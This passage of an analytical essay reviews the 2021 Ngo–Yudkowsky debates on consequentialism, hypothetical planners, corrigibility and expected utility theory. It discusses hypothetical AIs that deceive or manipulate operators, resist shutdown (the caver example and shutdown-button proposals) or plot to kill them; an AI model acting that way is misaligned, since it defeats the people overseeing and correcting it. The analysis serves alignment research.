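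The pump is a good argument that something can be dangerous without having a mind, but it doesn't show which real machines resemble it. Ngo went straight to that question. He asked why anyone should expect training to produce a strong general search rather than a more limited mind that also scores well. Yudkowsky answered that it depended on how hard the training optimized. He argued that a difficult problem breaks down into many subproblems, and that training will often find one set of patterns that works for all of them before it finds a separate solution to each. Because nobody trained the pump, it is not evidence for or against these claims about training.

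### "Nonwet water"

Ngo then imagined a system that makes much better plans than any human but only writes them down for people to read. He called it "epistemic" because it would supply knowledge and leave others to act. Yudkowsky asked what criterion the system was using to select the plans. He said that if a superintelligence designs nanomachines, having people read the DNA sequences and retype them into an email to a laboratory is not obviously safer than letting the system send them directly.

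Ngo returned to the example of vision and asked why a planning system couldn't be non-consequentialist about which plans it outputs, if the visual cortex can be non-consequentialist about which objects it recognizes. He guessed the reply would be that people can reward only the plans that look good to them, so the system might learn to write plans that win approval instead of plans that work.

After the break Yudkowsky agreed that a system selected for winning approval would still be steering towards an outcome, the approval itself. His more basic objection was that even if training produced exactly what the engineers wanted, the system would still output plans that lead to high-scoring outcomes when people follow them. He told Ngo, "You're asking for nonwet water!" He said the consequentialism was in the work itself, which even a time machine with no thoughts could do. Someone who proposed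 plans whose outcomes do not score high on anything, he said, would lie on the ground twitching at random, because preferring any other result already means steering towards it.

This is true given Yudkowsky's definition, since a plan is something selected because of where it leads. But it settles little, because Ngo's question had two possible meanings. A planning system could choose a plan because of what would happen if somebody followed it, or because of what will happen once the system prints it. Yudkowsky had shown only that every useful planner does the first, and Ngo soon found an example of a planner that does the first but not the second.

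### The hypothetical planner

Ngo described a system that takes a situation and a goal and outputs a plan for getting from one to the other. He then supposed that people give it a situation they are not in. The system is still consequentialist in one sense, because its plan would work in that situation. But Ngo thought that an agent that directly tries to achieve goals in its actual situation is consequentialist in a different sense.

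Yudkowsky accepted that this was a coherent thing to want to build. He said there might be a safety difference "on the margins", and that the planner would be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous", because it would not be optimizing the real universe. This was his largest concession to Ngo during the session, and he attached several reservations.

One was that engineers could train a system by rewarding it for planning in hypothetical situations and get one that does not care strictly about hypothetical situations, just as natural selection rewarded fitness and produced humans who do not care strictly about fitness. He also warned that a plan that would kill its readers or corrupt their thinking in the imagined situation might do the same to its real readers. And somebody could describe the actual world to the planner. It would then be the dangerous consequentialist people had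 feared, though its insides had not changed and it had not begun to care about anything. He recommended repeating this last case as an exercise until people could see that the danger had been in the structure of planning all along.

Soares interrupted because he expected some future readers to object that the hypothetical planner only describes plans that would work if executed, while the frightening agent executes them. Yudkowsky agreed that this was a real difference, but said that only one line of code in an outer program separated the two, so the planner itself was liable to be dangerous in many ways.

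The argument about the line of code is strong where somebody has a reason to add the line, as a company would if it could have its plans carried out automatically. It is weaker as an argument about the planner without that line, because a system can be one line of code away from executing its plans without being at all inclined to mislead the people who read them.

### One per cent

Ngo tried to explain how training might keep the planner on the right side of that difference. He imagined restricting its plans so heavily that only the broad details got through. He thought part of a plan helps the person who carries it out and part works against that person. He did not think anyone could separate the two, but he thought one might be much larger than the other. Yudkowsky compared this to brewing a potion with a Good Part and a Bad Part and hoping to keep the Good Part. He said an outcome pump's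 actions do not divide into making paperclips and deceiving the people next to it, because all of them are just outputs that lead to paperclips.

Yudkowsky said he could write a perfectly safe program that outputs a short, high-level plan, with a single line of code telling Ngo to go and save the world. He thought the danger came from how hard a system has to work to find a plan, and that if people could already find and follow a short plan that saved the world, they would be doing it. When he asked what work Ngo wanted done, Ngo replied that he had no particular plan in mind and only wanted to be clearer about consequentialism.

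Ngo agreed that people can reason about extremely capable systems only from the work to be done. But he asked whether training could lead a system just capable enough to make plans and do research beyond humanity's ability to spend 99% of its time on the problem itself and 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. He meant these as rough categories for an observer, not divisions inside the AI.

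Yudkowsky replied that a system that designs nanosystems and spends 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators is lethal. For the system to be safe, he said, that fraction would have to be so small that the system never finished the thought that a certain action would kill them. One per cent of a year is more than three and a half days, and a fast machine could think a great deal in that time.

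But his answer changed the example from manipulation to killing, and neither man asked how good the system would be at using its 1%. A chemist can spend three days on a legal problem and get nowhere. Ngo's split is reassuring only if the system is similarly bad at dealing with people. Later in the session, he asked how much extra reward a nanoengineering AI would get from starting to model humans, compared with getting better at nanoengineering. If the answer is very little, training would put little pressure on the system to learn to deal with people.

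Yudkowsky answered that people have skills that evolution never rewarded, such as building nuclear power plants. He had made the same argument about theorem proving on 5 September. Ngo thought people have such skills because of the genomic bottleneck, which makes every generation learn afresh. He felt they had already discussed this and suggested moving on.

When Ngo summarized the session on 10 September, he wrote that Yudkowsky thought no training regime leads to the split of 99% and 1%. Yudkowsky corrected him, as he had over the word "will" in the first summary. He said he meant only the training regimes that people come up with first, and he accepted that a safe planner was possible in principle.

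### Beavers, proteins and nanomachines

Ngo also asked what separated AIs that play chess at a human level from AIs that could colonize galaxies. Yudkowsky said the difference was generality, which comes from being able to learn new domains. He considered whether an AI could design nanosystems the way a beaver builds dams, with specialized abilities and no general one, and answered "perhaps, but not by default". He noted that many human skills would be useful to animals, yet no animal smelts iron to make better claws. He admitted that animals are an unreliable guide, since computers play chess and no animal does. Ngo added that some things, such as wheels that spin, are easy for engineers and very hard for evolution, and that people could fill the gaps in a less general AI's abilities.

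The most concrete case was protein folding. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins without general intelligence, and Ngo asked how designing nanotechnology differed from that task. Yudkowsky thought this might be a crux for him. If the two tasks posed the same kinds of challenge, he said, people could perhaps go ahead with a future AlphaFold 3 that would be just as safe. He did not believe the challenges were the same, but the chat moved on before either of them listed the differences.

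In the hopeful case, Yudkowsky imagined many shallow patterns adding up to "a consequentialist nanoengineer" that never learns enough about the wider world to notice the humans in it. He called this one of the more plausible miracles that anyone could specify in advance. So a system could be consequentialist in his sense and still be fairly safe, provided it was narrow. Here the two men disagreed about what nanotechnology requires, and their disagreement didn't depend on the word "consequentialist".

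Ngo was also optimistic because humans are very imperfect consequentialists, and their goals, rules and styles of reasoning vary a great deal between cultures. He thought an AI only slightly above human level might be just as irregular, in ways its makers chose. Yudkowsky thought the irregularities were already fading at the level of Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann. He also thought a pivotal act would need an AI noticeably better than humans at nanoengineering.

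Ngo suggested two acts that might need less. An AI could help monitor all AGI projects, so that the United States and China could work together without either fearing that the other was secretly racing, or it could produce arguments and demonstrations compelling enough to make leaders slow down. Yudkowsky considered effective monitoring politically impossible. He classed sufficiently compelling arguments as superhuman manipulation, which he thought was about the worst domain for trying to align an AI.

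### Ngo's definition and Yudkowsky's comments

Ngo gave his plainest definition in the debates in the write-up of 10 September: "consequentialism = problem-solving skills + using those skills to choose actions which achieve goals". An AI that works out the best plan for a hypothetical scenario has the problem-solving skills, and Ngo agreed that it does consequentialist reasoning. But he said it does so "without itself being a consequentialist", because it does not choose what to say to achieve its own goals.

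Ngo's definition of consequentialism applies to a system, while Yudkowsky's applies to an output or the work of finding it. A planner can therefore fail to meet Ngo's definition even if every plan it writes meets Yudkowsky's.

Yudkowsky left about ten comments on the document, none of them about the definition. In several he complained, as he later did in his preface, that people treat whatever he happens to mention as his main idea. For example, he changed Ngo's "the core concept" to "a concept". Ngo replied on 12 September that consequentialism had seemed to be the idea behind the "deep problem-solving patterns" of the first session. He said that if it was not central for Yudkowsky, he would be interested to hear what role it played.

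Soares pointed out the difference in meaning in notes dated 12 September. He wrote that the two were approaching the concept "from very different angles", and he called Yudkowsky's version "Eliezer!consequentialism". His first point was that "the consequentialism is in the plan, not the cognition."

### Three ways out of a cave

A small example shows how the two definitions come apart. A cave has four forks, each with a left and a right branch, so there are 16 routes, and only one leads out. A computer has to print directions for a lost caver. Directions that pick the one good route out of 16 represent log₂ 16 = 4 bits of optimization. Three different systems could print them:

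- (a) A stored table. A surveyor once walked all 16 routes and wrote down the one that leads out, and the computer looks it up.
- (b) A planner that takes a description of any cave, works out where each route ends and prints the best one.
- (c) A planner that predicts what will happen if it prints each possible message, and prints the message that ends with the caver outside.

Suppose the correct route is left, right, right, left. If the caver follows directions exactly, all three systems print that route. Now suppose he always takes the wrong branch at the first fork.

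| System | Prints for a careful caver | Prints for the caver who gets the first fork wrong | Output consequentialist in Yudkowsky's sense? | System a consequentialist in Ngo's sense? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Stored table | Left, right, right, left | Left, right, right, left | Yes | No |
| (b) Planner for described caves | Left, right, right, left | Left, right, right, left | Yes | No |
| (c) Planner that predicts the effects of its messages | Left, right, right, left | Right, right, right, left | Yes | Yes |

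All three outputs are consequentialist in Yudkowsky's sense, because something selected them for the outcomes they lead to. The surveyor did this for the table long ago, much as a cat's past failures shaped the movements it makes today. Only (c) is a consequentialist in Ngo's sense. The table has no problem-solving skills, and (b) has them but does not choose its message based on what the message will do.

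Only (c) gets the careless caver out, and it gives him a false direction because that works. In this case he would probably be grateful. But if he were about to unplug the computer, and that would keep him from getting out, (c) might print something to stop him, whereas (b) would still print the route.

The example also clarifies Yudkowsky's remark about giving the planner the actual world. Given a map of the real cave, (b) still only prints the correct route through it. It becomes (c) if someone describes to it a situation in which the possible moves are messages on its own screen, and then sends its answer to the screen. That is a small change, as Yudkowsky said, but a person or a training process has to make it.

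(b) is not harmless either. If the only way out runs through a passage that will collapse on another group of cavers, and the description doesn't mention them, (b) prints that route anyway. Honest printing helps only if the reader can spot the problem, and perhaps nobody could spot it in a plan for building nanomachines. Yudkowsky's emphasis on the plan fits this danger well, because the danger is the same whichever system wrote the directions.

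Once the systems have separate names, Ngo and Yudkowsky have no reason to disagree about what each would print. They still disagree about how likely training is to produce (c) when the engineers wanted (b). If the cavers in training all follow directions exactly, (b) and (c) score the same, so training favours neither. If some cavers make mistakes and the engineers reward the system whenever somebody gets out, (c) scores higher. Checking the printed route against a map instead would favour (b), but it requires the engineers to know the right answer already, which they usually would not for problems beyond human ability.

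A table would not work for harder problems. With 40 forks there are more than a trillion routes, too many for any surveyor to walk, so the system would need a general method. This supports Yudkowsky's view that hard tasks require real search, but it doesn't settle whether the system would be (b) or (c), because both search. Ngo thought training might keep a system close to (b), at least while it was only somewhat better than humans. Yudkowsky expected that the training methods available in time would fail to do this, and neither gave a probability.

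### Plans like lasers

In his notes of 12 September, Soares gave the fullest argument that consequentialism is in the plan. He imagined a plan for gaining wealth and acclaim by founding a company. Most such plans would fail. If one succeeds almost every time, whatever competitors do, it must include ways of noticing obstacles and getting around them, perhaps with superhumanly good methods of analysing competitors' psychology and exploiting their weaknesses. Soares thought such a plan was frightening no matter who or what had written it. He applied the same reasoning when an AI revises its plans as it goes, or when people and an AI revise them together, as long as the arrangement works.

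Soares then argued that a plan works only to the extent that it is consequentialist in Yudkowsky's sense. He said that if GPT-3 wrote a detailed plan for saving the world, some steps would be impossible, some would ignore the circumstances and some would undo others. His example of the last was trading five oranges for two apples and then the two apples for four oranges, which loses an orange. On 8 September Yudkowsky had compared thoughts that all point the same way to the photons in a laser. Soares applied the comparison to plans, saying that a good plan "lases".

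Soares needed two properties, steps that fit together and the ability to correct course. The steps of a cake recipe fit together perfectly, but the recipe can't respond if someone turns the oven off. A plan that has to reach a distant goal in a changing world must also correct its course, and this second property is the one that causes trouble for corrigibility. An AI is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down without resisting or steering them.

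Soares compared a plan to a laser that has to refocus when it meets fog and change direction when it meets a mirror in order to hit a small, distant target. In this analogy, shutting an AI down is like scattering the beam, and changing what it plans for is like holding up a mirror. People want the plan to give way to these two disturbances but overcome all others, which Soares described as asking for "a very unnatural sort of object". Yudkowsky replied "GOOD ANALOGY", and said it conveyed why corrigibility is actively contrary to being a powerful generator of plans and not just a separate feature that engineers could add.

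Yudkowsky's evidence came from attempts to design the exception. He said that a roomful of people at a workshop had spent several days trying to describe a system that lets people shut it down but does not steer them into doing so, and that every proposal had failed. In a comment on the published transcript, he described two typical failures. Under one scheme, the AI behaved as though the shutdown button would never be pressed, so it would tend to redesign itself without the useless button. Under another, it behaved as though the button had a fixed chance of being pressed, say 10%. If it then committed itself to getting the button pressed in the event that perpetual motion was impossible, it would calculate a chance of nearly 90% that perpetual motion was possible.

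Yudkowsky also rejected a proposal by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which the AI is uncertain about what people value and accepts correction because it gives the AI information about those values. He objected that the AI would lose this reason to defer to people once it had learned everything it could from them. He was also unimpressed by demonstrations that some simpler system does not avoid being shut down. A system that learns only from situations it has already been in, and cannot imagine new ones, may never learn to avoid shutdown, but he thought such results did not apply to powerful agents.

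These failures are good evidence that the problem is hard for agents that maximize expected utility. Yudkowsky knew that listeners would propose building an agent without explicit utilities. He thought this missed the point, because any agent good enough at its job would have the same structure underneath. Much of the argument depends on that claim, and the failed proposals do not establish it.

The analogy also assumes that the laser's target leaves out the wishes of the people interfering with it. A taxi driver finds a way round roadworks but still stops when the passenger asks, because the driver's goal includes the passenger's wishes. The analogy does not rule out an AI like this. But Soares noted that the mathematical arguments for coherent plans "say nothing about which direction" a plan must point, so more capability alone would not produce such an AI.

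Soares guessed that Ngo understood and perhaps even accepted the argument, but thought people could save the world without laser-like plans. AlphaGo, GPT and AlphaFold could look like evidence for that. Soares expected that AIs built from shallow patterns would neither destroy nor save the world before a sharp change produced laser-like ones. He asked Ngo whether he had identified the disagreement correctly, but the published notes include only Yudkowsky's reply.

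### The work and the engine

After publication, the computer scientist Ramana Kumar pressed Yudkowsky on LessWrong about the same ambiguity. Kumar began with Soares's phrase about plans that funnel history. Only one course of events actually happens, so the possibilities that a plan rules out must exist in somebody's model. Kumar asked whether that model belonged to an outside observer or to the system itself.

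Bensinger answered by comparing consequentialists to funnels. If water keeps ending up in a container with a small opening and none has spilled, someone can reasonably suspect a funnel, even though the water could not have behaved differently.

Kumar then proposed two separate terms. An outcome pump is anything that reliably reaches a given outcome from many starting points, as judged by an observer. A consequentialist is something that has beliefs and chooses actions for their expected results, or has such choosing in its history. Any competent consequentialist is an outcome pump. Kumar took MIRI to be making the more substantial claim that only consequentialists can be outcome pumps. Fires and black holes looked like counterexamples, since both reach the same result from many starting points without choosing anything. But Kumar noted that nobody can easily redirect either to a new goal.

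Yudkowsky did not take up the reverse claim. He asked Kumar to forget about consequentialists in that sense and talk only about powerful outcome pumps. "Understand the work before understanding the engines," he wrote, because nearly every important concept was already implicit in the work. He made an exception for when people point to a human who once did a similar job without the dangerous side effects. Explaining such a case requires looking at the human engine and its circumstances, and he did not expect more general outcome pumps to repeat it. Another reader suspected that, historically, people arrived at the abstract idea of work by thinking about particular engines.

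This is Yudkowsky's clearest statement that he was not using "consequentialist" to mean a type of mind. Ngo's distinction remains, because it can also be stated in terms of work. In the cave, (b) selects routes by where they lead, while (c) selects messages that way. These are different jobs, even though both produce the same four words for a careful caver. We can't infer which job the system learned in training from which one the engineers wanted done.

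Kumar later came to agree in part with Yudkowsky (*All of Ramana Kumar's Comments + Replies*). Kumar wrote that if a system can robustly achieve things, it does not matter how. But Kumar considered it "still unresolved" whether a system can achieve things without being shaped like an optimizer.

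## 14 September 2021: does expected utility theory predict anything?

Ngo opened the next session by arguing that Yudkowsky was trusting the idea of consequentialism too far, as he had once done with recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design, the improved AI improves it further, and so on. The two then spent most of three hours discussing how far anyone should trust an abstract theory about machines that nobody has built. They argued most about expected utility theory.

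### A correct argument about the wrong subject

In 2008 Yudkowsky argued with Hanson about how fast AI would advance, and recursive self-improvement was his strongest reply to Hanson's objections. Deep learning then produced large gains without recursive self-improvement, as researchers trained bigger networks on more chips. Ngo thought Yudkowsky had paid too much attention to a powerful abstraction and too little to how messy such abstractions become in the real world.

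Yudkowsky agreed that he had made a foreseeable mistake, but thought it was a different one. He compared it to a start-up whose founders worry about serving a million users, and may have sound ideas about how to do it, but fail because they cannot hire enough programmers to build the app. Similarly, he had looked for an interesting reason why Hanson might be wrong and missed a boring one, that applying 10,000 of Google's AI chips to a problem would work. He called this making a correct argument about the wrong subject matter. He also said that Ngo had the old argument slightly wrong. Recursive self-improvement was supposed to make an already capable AI much more capable, and he had never said it was how AI would reach human level.

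Ngo at first found the distinction mainly semantic, but a few minutes later he gave a better reply. He said Yudkowsky had needed an unstated premise to get from recursive self-improvement to a forecast, which was that nothing else would come along and make the idea much less relevant. Ngo said that with this premise included, the argument was incorrect. Yudkowsky answered "Sure", and added that people should learn to state such premises aloud.

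Ngo then applied the point to 2021. He said that the argument from consequentialism to human extinction needs a similar premise, and that anyone who expects another surprising revolution in AI should trust the premise less, even without knowing what the revolution will be. Yudkowsky thought it entirely reasonable to expect a surprise before AGI, but he objected to expecting one with particular benefits, which he compared to hoping to win the lottery because the first ball is a 37. He also saw little connection between the two ideas and considered consequentialism much simpler.

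The precedent supports Ngo's caution more than his optimism. AI advanced sooner and by simpler means than Yudkowsky had argued in 2008, because of what he overlooked. If abstract arguments miss things, that should widen a forecast in both directions. Ngo maintained that the messiness of the real world predictably makes an abstraction less applicable. Even if he was right, an AI that doesn't fit the idea of consequentialism well could still be dangerous for some other reason.

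### "Miracle" and "honour"

Yudkowsky asked whether he hadn't already covered Ngo's point by saying that people should prepare for an unknown "miracle" that could come from anywhere. Ngo didn't remember this advice. He took "miracle" to mean an event with a negligible chance, which nobody prepares for. He searched the transcript and found that Yudkowsky had told people to hold their minds open for a miracle, but he hadn't read this as practical advice. By "miracle" Yudkowsky meant a good surprise that his own model gave him no reason to expect. He would say only that the probability of one saving humanity was below 10%, largely because people were unprepared to take advantage of a miracle if it came.

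Ngo wrote that he was now "significantly less confident about how much we actually disagree", at least about AI cognition. Yudkowsky still saw a difference: "There is something forbidden in my model that is not forbidden in yours." Ngo thought this was partly correct. He had in mind a broad range of ways Yudkowsky might be wrong about consequentialism, rather than a single miracle. Their remaining disagreement was about probability, since Ngo gave ordinary odds to developments that Yudkowsky would have counted as miracles.

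Ngo and Yudkowsky also misunderstood each other over a pronoun. Ngo had asked what sort of thing a person's utility function assigns numbers to. Instead of answering, Yudkowsky suggested an exercise in which a student looks at choices that supposedly violate expected utility, works out how to extract money from whoever makes them, and repeats this a few dozen times. Ngo offered the test case of an agent that turns down money out of a sense of honour. Yudkowsky thought that either honour is something "you can see as helping to navigate a path through time to a destination", or optimization for other outcomes would not have produced it.

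Ngo took "you" to mean the agent. He objected that people often don't see scruples such as their instinct not to kill as a means to anything, although evolution produced them. Yudkowsky replied that this was a defect in people's insight into their own consequentialist structure, not a departure from that structure. Similarly, a shepherd can count sheep correctly without knowing why 2 + 2 = 4. After twelve minutes Ngo realized that "you" meant somebody observing the agent. Yudkowsky said he would not have thought to credit anything less than a superintelligence with so much self-knowledge.

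While clearing this up, they found a separate disagreement. Evolution shaped people for an environment very different from a modern city. Ngo thought that people are consequentialists in the new environment only because they can reflect on their own reasoning, or because the two environments are strongly similar. Yudkowsky called this false. He thought that the brain is large but "the coherence in it is simple", and that a simple pattern can carry over between situations that have little in common. He had made the same claim about deep patterns on 5 September, and again he offered no way to measure how simple a pattern is.

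Nobody answered Ngo's original question about what a utility function is defined over, and much of the later criticism of expected utility theory depends on that question.

### Oranges, apples and the theorems

During the session Yudkowsky ranked three of his terms from most technical to simplest: "expected utility", "consequentialism" and "navigating a path through time". He thought something was lost at each step. Ngo later recalled in a comment that Yudkowsky had taken up "consequentialism" mainly because people kept misunderstanding "expected utility maximisation". Coherence, the property that connects "consequentialism" to the mathematics of expected utility, helps explain what is lost.

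In Soares's example, a trader swaps five oranges for two apples, then the two apples for four oranges. If the trader values every orange at *o* and every apple at *a*, the first trade is worth making only if 2*a* is at least 5*o*, and the second only if 4*o* is at least 2*a*. Together these require 4*o* to be at least 5*o*, which is impossible if oranges are worth anything, so no fixed pair of values explains both trades. A trader whose choices are coherent never trades in such a loop, and an observer can describe those choices by giving each fruit a value.

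Utility and probability extend this to choices with uncertain results. The best-known theorem, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s, starts from an agent's preferences between lotteries, options that yield various outcomes with known probabilities. It has four assumptions:

- **Completeness.** For any two lotteries X and Y, the agent likes X at least as much as Y, or Y at least as much as X.
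- **Transitivity.** If the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Independence.** If the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a 30% chance of X to a 30% chance of Y when the other 70% leads to the same Z in both cases. The same holds for any other probability above zero and below one.
- **Continuity.** If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse.

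An agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

The claim about losing oranges comes from money-pump arguments, not from the theorem. These arguments try to show that an agent who violates one of the theorem's conditions will accept a series of trades that leaves it worse off by its own standards. The argument about AI has a further premise, that a sufficiently capable system will not throw away what it values. Such a system would therefore meet the conditions and behave as though it were maximizing expected utility. Whether this follows depends on how good the money-pump arguments are. On 14 September Ngo asked what expected utility theory had ever predicted, rather than challenging those arguments.

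### The demand for advance predictions

Before moving on to geopolitics, Ngo wanted a quick clarification about whether successful predictions in economics were important evidence for expected utility theory. Yudkowsky thought economics was far too narrow a place to look. He called the Apollo space programme much deeper evidence, because evolution had trained "protein blobs to run around the savanna" and they had also gone to the moon.

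Apollo is good evidence that abilities can carry over to tasks nobody selected for. It is weaker evidence for expected utility theory, because its planners didn't need complete or even consistent preferences. Ngo was asking instead for predictions that someone had made with the theory and that had then come true.

Yudkowsky said there were few of those, because people had already made all of the theory's deep predictions for shallower reasons. He illustrated this with a short dialogue about evolutionary psychology, which predicts that people will enjoy activities associated with reproduction, such as orgasms. A sceptic in the dialogue replies that this is common sense and therefore not a prediction. Yudkowsky thought such a sceptic lacks a sense of how things could have been otherwise, since organisms might have wanted to roll down hills instead.

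Ngo accepted that most of a good theory's predictions will be familiar. But he said researchers had derived a range of new predictions from evolution, and that expected utility theory should yield some too if it was as powerful as Yudkowsky thought. He also pointed out that people have often misapplied evolutionary psychology, and that it is hard to tell when they are doing this without asking them to predict something in advance.

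When pressed for a prediction, Yudkowsky said that a large neural network trained until it solves many novel problems will tend to assign weights to aspects of outcomes and to the possible ways events could unfold. He said it would then use the product of the two weights, "by default, usually, roughly", to divide limited resources between competing plans. For example, an AI with one spare hour would spend it on a plan with a 60% chance of a result worth 10 (expected value 6) rather than one with a 10% chance of a result worth 40 (expected value 4).

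This was the most specific claim either man made about the subject that day, and it could turn out to be false. A network might solve novel problems while following habits that no set of weights on outcomes describes. But Yudkowsky didn't say how inexact the multiplication could be before it counted as evidence against his claim, and in 2021 nobody could check. Researchers have since begun testing whether language models have coherent preferences.

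Ngo replied that he had asked for predictions that had already succeeded. Yudkowsky answered that the theory had correctly predicted that people want some things more than others, consider some events more likely than others, and prefer actions likely to lead to what they want most. He also gave the prediction that if a regulation stops people from making money one way, they will look for another. In a summary posted under the Ngo and Yudkowsky transcript, a commenter added that people usually pick up a $50 bill they see on the ground.

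Nobody doubts these predictions, but someone who had never heard of expected utility would make them too, so they are little evidence for it over other accounts of how people choose. Ngo said that any theory can agree with what we already know. Yudkowsky answered that this is true only when people derive the theory's predictions incorrectly, and Ngo replied that they were debating whether Yudkowsky was deriving his own correctly.

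By now Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about method. Ngo said people easily overestimate how well an elegant theory fits the data they already have, and that falsifiable predictions are almost the only reliable protection against this. He was surprised that Yudkowsky did not seem to consider the lack of such predictions even a regrettable weakness. Yudkowsky answered that he would love to have a theory with detailed, confirmed advance predictions, and that he would also like ten billion dollars. He said there were only two major data points on general optimizers, natural selection and human beings, and both were already in. In his view, people could either reason from those two as validly as possible, or profess humility and rely on other theories without admitting it. Ngo thought the shortage of data made it worse that the theory had made no new predictions about the two available cases.

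Yudkowsky then asked whether numbers, addition and probability were also deep fundamental theories. Ngo said that they were, and that all three had led to successful novel predictions. For probability, he cited most applications of the central limit theorem, which says that the sum of many independent random quantities tends to follow a bell curve. A statistician can use the theorem to predict that 10,000 coin tosses will very probably give between 4,900 and 5,100 heads. Yudkowsky replied that he could then claim every optimization algorithm that uses expected utility, such as methods for deciding when to stop searching and take the best offer, as a successful prediction of expected utility theory. He called this "cheap and indeed invalid" as evidence about what goes on inside AGIs. Ngo thought such algorithms were better than nothing but reflected fairly shallow properties of the theory.

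Both answers rely on an assumption that has to be checked separately. The bell curve describes coin tosses because the tosses are independent, which has to be established for the coins in question. A rule for when to stop searching works for any searcher who follows it, but that doesn't show that a trained network would follow it.

Yudkowsky said he was less certain than he would be about thermodynamics, where he would simply tell people that nobody can build a perpetual motion machine, without debating it. Here he said only that things looked a certain way to him, and he kept watching for a miracle. He compared himself to a person lost in a forest who works out which way is north without complaining that there is no theory of forests, but who walks less confidently than someone with a map. Ngo replied that he thought they were less lost than Yudkowsky believed. He therefore considered any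 weakness in the theory relevant, since the theory implied that they were lost.

Soares felt that the discussion was going in circles. He suspected a disagreement about which conclusions people may draw from which observations, and suggested that Yudkowsky and Ngo paraphrase each other. Yudkowsky said he would find this harder than usual, because "epistemic helplessness" was painful to type out, and they moved on to governments. Near the end of the day, Yudkowsky returned to the subject. Ngo had asked about his objections to an essay by Christiano on takeoff speed, and Yudkowsky wondered whether Ngo had also required the theories in that essay to make advance predictions. He suspected that people apply this standard very selectively. It was fair to question Ngo's consistency, but doing so didn't provide the predictions he had asked for.

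### Thermodynamics, capitalism and the burden of proof

When MIRI published the transcript, John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who sympathized with Yudkowsky, offered the kind of prediction Ngo had asked for in the comments. A bacterium needs several resources, including energy and amino acids, and can often turn substance A into substance B and back. Running both reactions at once wastes energy, so the bacterium should suppress one of them. Wentworth extended this to whole networks of reactions. He predicted that, at any given time, a biologist should be able to assign each substance a value so that the cell suppresses every reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products. He had seen no data on whether this holds.

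Another commenter, Adam Shimi, worried that Wentworth could explain away a failed prediction, because he had added that if one failed, the apparently wasted resources would probably turn out to have some unknown use. Wentworth replied that this was also a prediction, and that it would count very heavily against expected utility theory if biologists investigated an apparent waste and found no hidden use. Ngo called the example very useful and wanted more like it.

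Wentworth also said he sees coherence and consequentialism as distinct. A physical system can behave as though it had consistent utilities without choosing anything, and a system with resources to spare can waste many of them and still reach its goals. Ngo thought Yudkowsky would see the two concepts as closely connected. The distinction matters because, if Wentworth's prediction is correct, bacteria are coherent about their chemistry, yet nobody fears that they will manipulate people.

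One reader brought up thermodynamics again, saying that if a machine seemed to beat the theory's limits on efficiency, he would look for a hidden source of energy before doubting the theory. A commenter called dxu developed the comparison using the conservation of energy, which follows from a theorem connecting it to a symmetry in the laws of physics. Someone who knows this can no longer coherently imagine a universe like ours where energy isn't conserved. dxu argued that general worries about bias or missing predictions carry little weight against a theory of that kind. Critics have to do things "the hard way", by finding a specific difference between AGI and the cases the theory already covers and showing that this difference undermines the conclusion.

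Ngo replied that this put the burden of proof in the wrong place. People have proposed grand connections between AGI and capitalism, between intelligence and ethics, and between self-improvement and the evolution of cultures. Anyone who had to accept each of these until they could refute it in detail would end up believing all of them. Lukas Gloor, another reader, thought that bad grand theories are easy to recognize because counterexamples come to mind easily. Ngo doubted this, since a defender of the capitalism theory could describe human extinction as capitalism becoming ever more destructive. He asked how to tell a counterexample from an unusual instance of the theory, and Gloor said his only reply was "You know it when you see it". Ngo granted that Yudkowsky should trust his own intuitions, but he was asking what other people should believe if they did not have time to acquire those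 intuitions.

Ngo had the better argument on this point. Physicists are confident in the conservation of energy because they have both a proof and strong evidence that the proof's premise is true of our universe. Expected utility theory also has a proof, but in 2021 nobody had comparable evidence that future AIs would meet the theorem's conditions.

Yudkowsky said that Ngo had put probability theory and Newton's theory of gravity "into the same bucket". Newton's theory is a claim about the world, and astronomers used it to predict where they would find Neptune. Probability theory, like calculus, is a tool for organizing such claims. The useful question to ask Newton was how he knew that the planets moved as his equations described, not what impressive object calculus had produced. Yudkowsky thought Ngo should likewise be asking how anyone knows that a real system ends up close to the abstraction.

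Ngo agreed that this was a proper question, but he first wanted to know whether the abstraction made sense outside a few artificial settings. He compared it to applying the theory of fluid dynamics to the economy. Money flows and markets can be turbulent, but nobody has said exactly what the theory would mean there, so if somebody asked him what was wrong with it, he would not know where to begin. Yudkowsky had the concept of consequentialism in his head and Ngo did not, so for Ngo, hearing that something was a prediction of consequentialism was much like hearing the financier George Soros say that something followed from his theory of reflexivity. Advance predictions were Ngo's backup plan for telling a precise idea from an evocative metaphor. The most reliable method would have been for Yudkowsky to explain the whole idea, which both men knew had been hard.

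### Does every behaviour maximize something?

Ngo's suspicion that the theory might be too vague to predict anything has a mathematical form, which Shah had set out in 2018. Take any agent, however foolish, and write down what it would do in every situation. Then define a utility function over complete histories of the world:

U(history) = 1 if the agent does in that history exactly what it would do, and 0 otherwise.

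The agent's actual behaviour is certain to score 1, and nothing can score higher, so the agent maximizes expected utility. By this construction, even the person twitching on the ground in Yudkowsky's example of 8 September is maximizing the utility of twitching. Ngo examined the objection in 2019 and concluded that Shah was broadly right.

The trick works only because the function ranks whole histories, including the agent's own movements. If the function can rank only how much fruit the trader has at the end of the day, trading oranges for apples and back is clearly a mistake. If it can also rank what happens along the way, the trader could enjoy trading and be willing to lose an orange for the enjoyment. The honourable agent who turns down money raises the same problem, since a theorist can treat honour as a means to wealth, as an outcome valued in itself or as an error. So it mattered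 that Ngo's question about what a utility function is defined over went unanswered on 14 September.

Yudkowsky's expositions of the idea answer part of this objection. He grants that logic alone cannot prove that all apples have the same utility, because a person may prefer some apples to others. His argument starts from what people say they care about and concerns whether their choices waste any of it. Developers also train AIs on results they can measure, such as a working program or a completed sale, and a system that is good at producing such results will look more like the fruit trader who counts oranges than the one who enjoys trading. But that prediction rests mainly on a premise about training, with some support from the theorem. People can debate that premise directly, as Ngo and Yudkowsky did on 8 September when they discussed whether training would produce a general search.

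### Preferences with gaps

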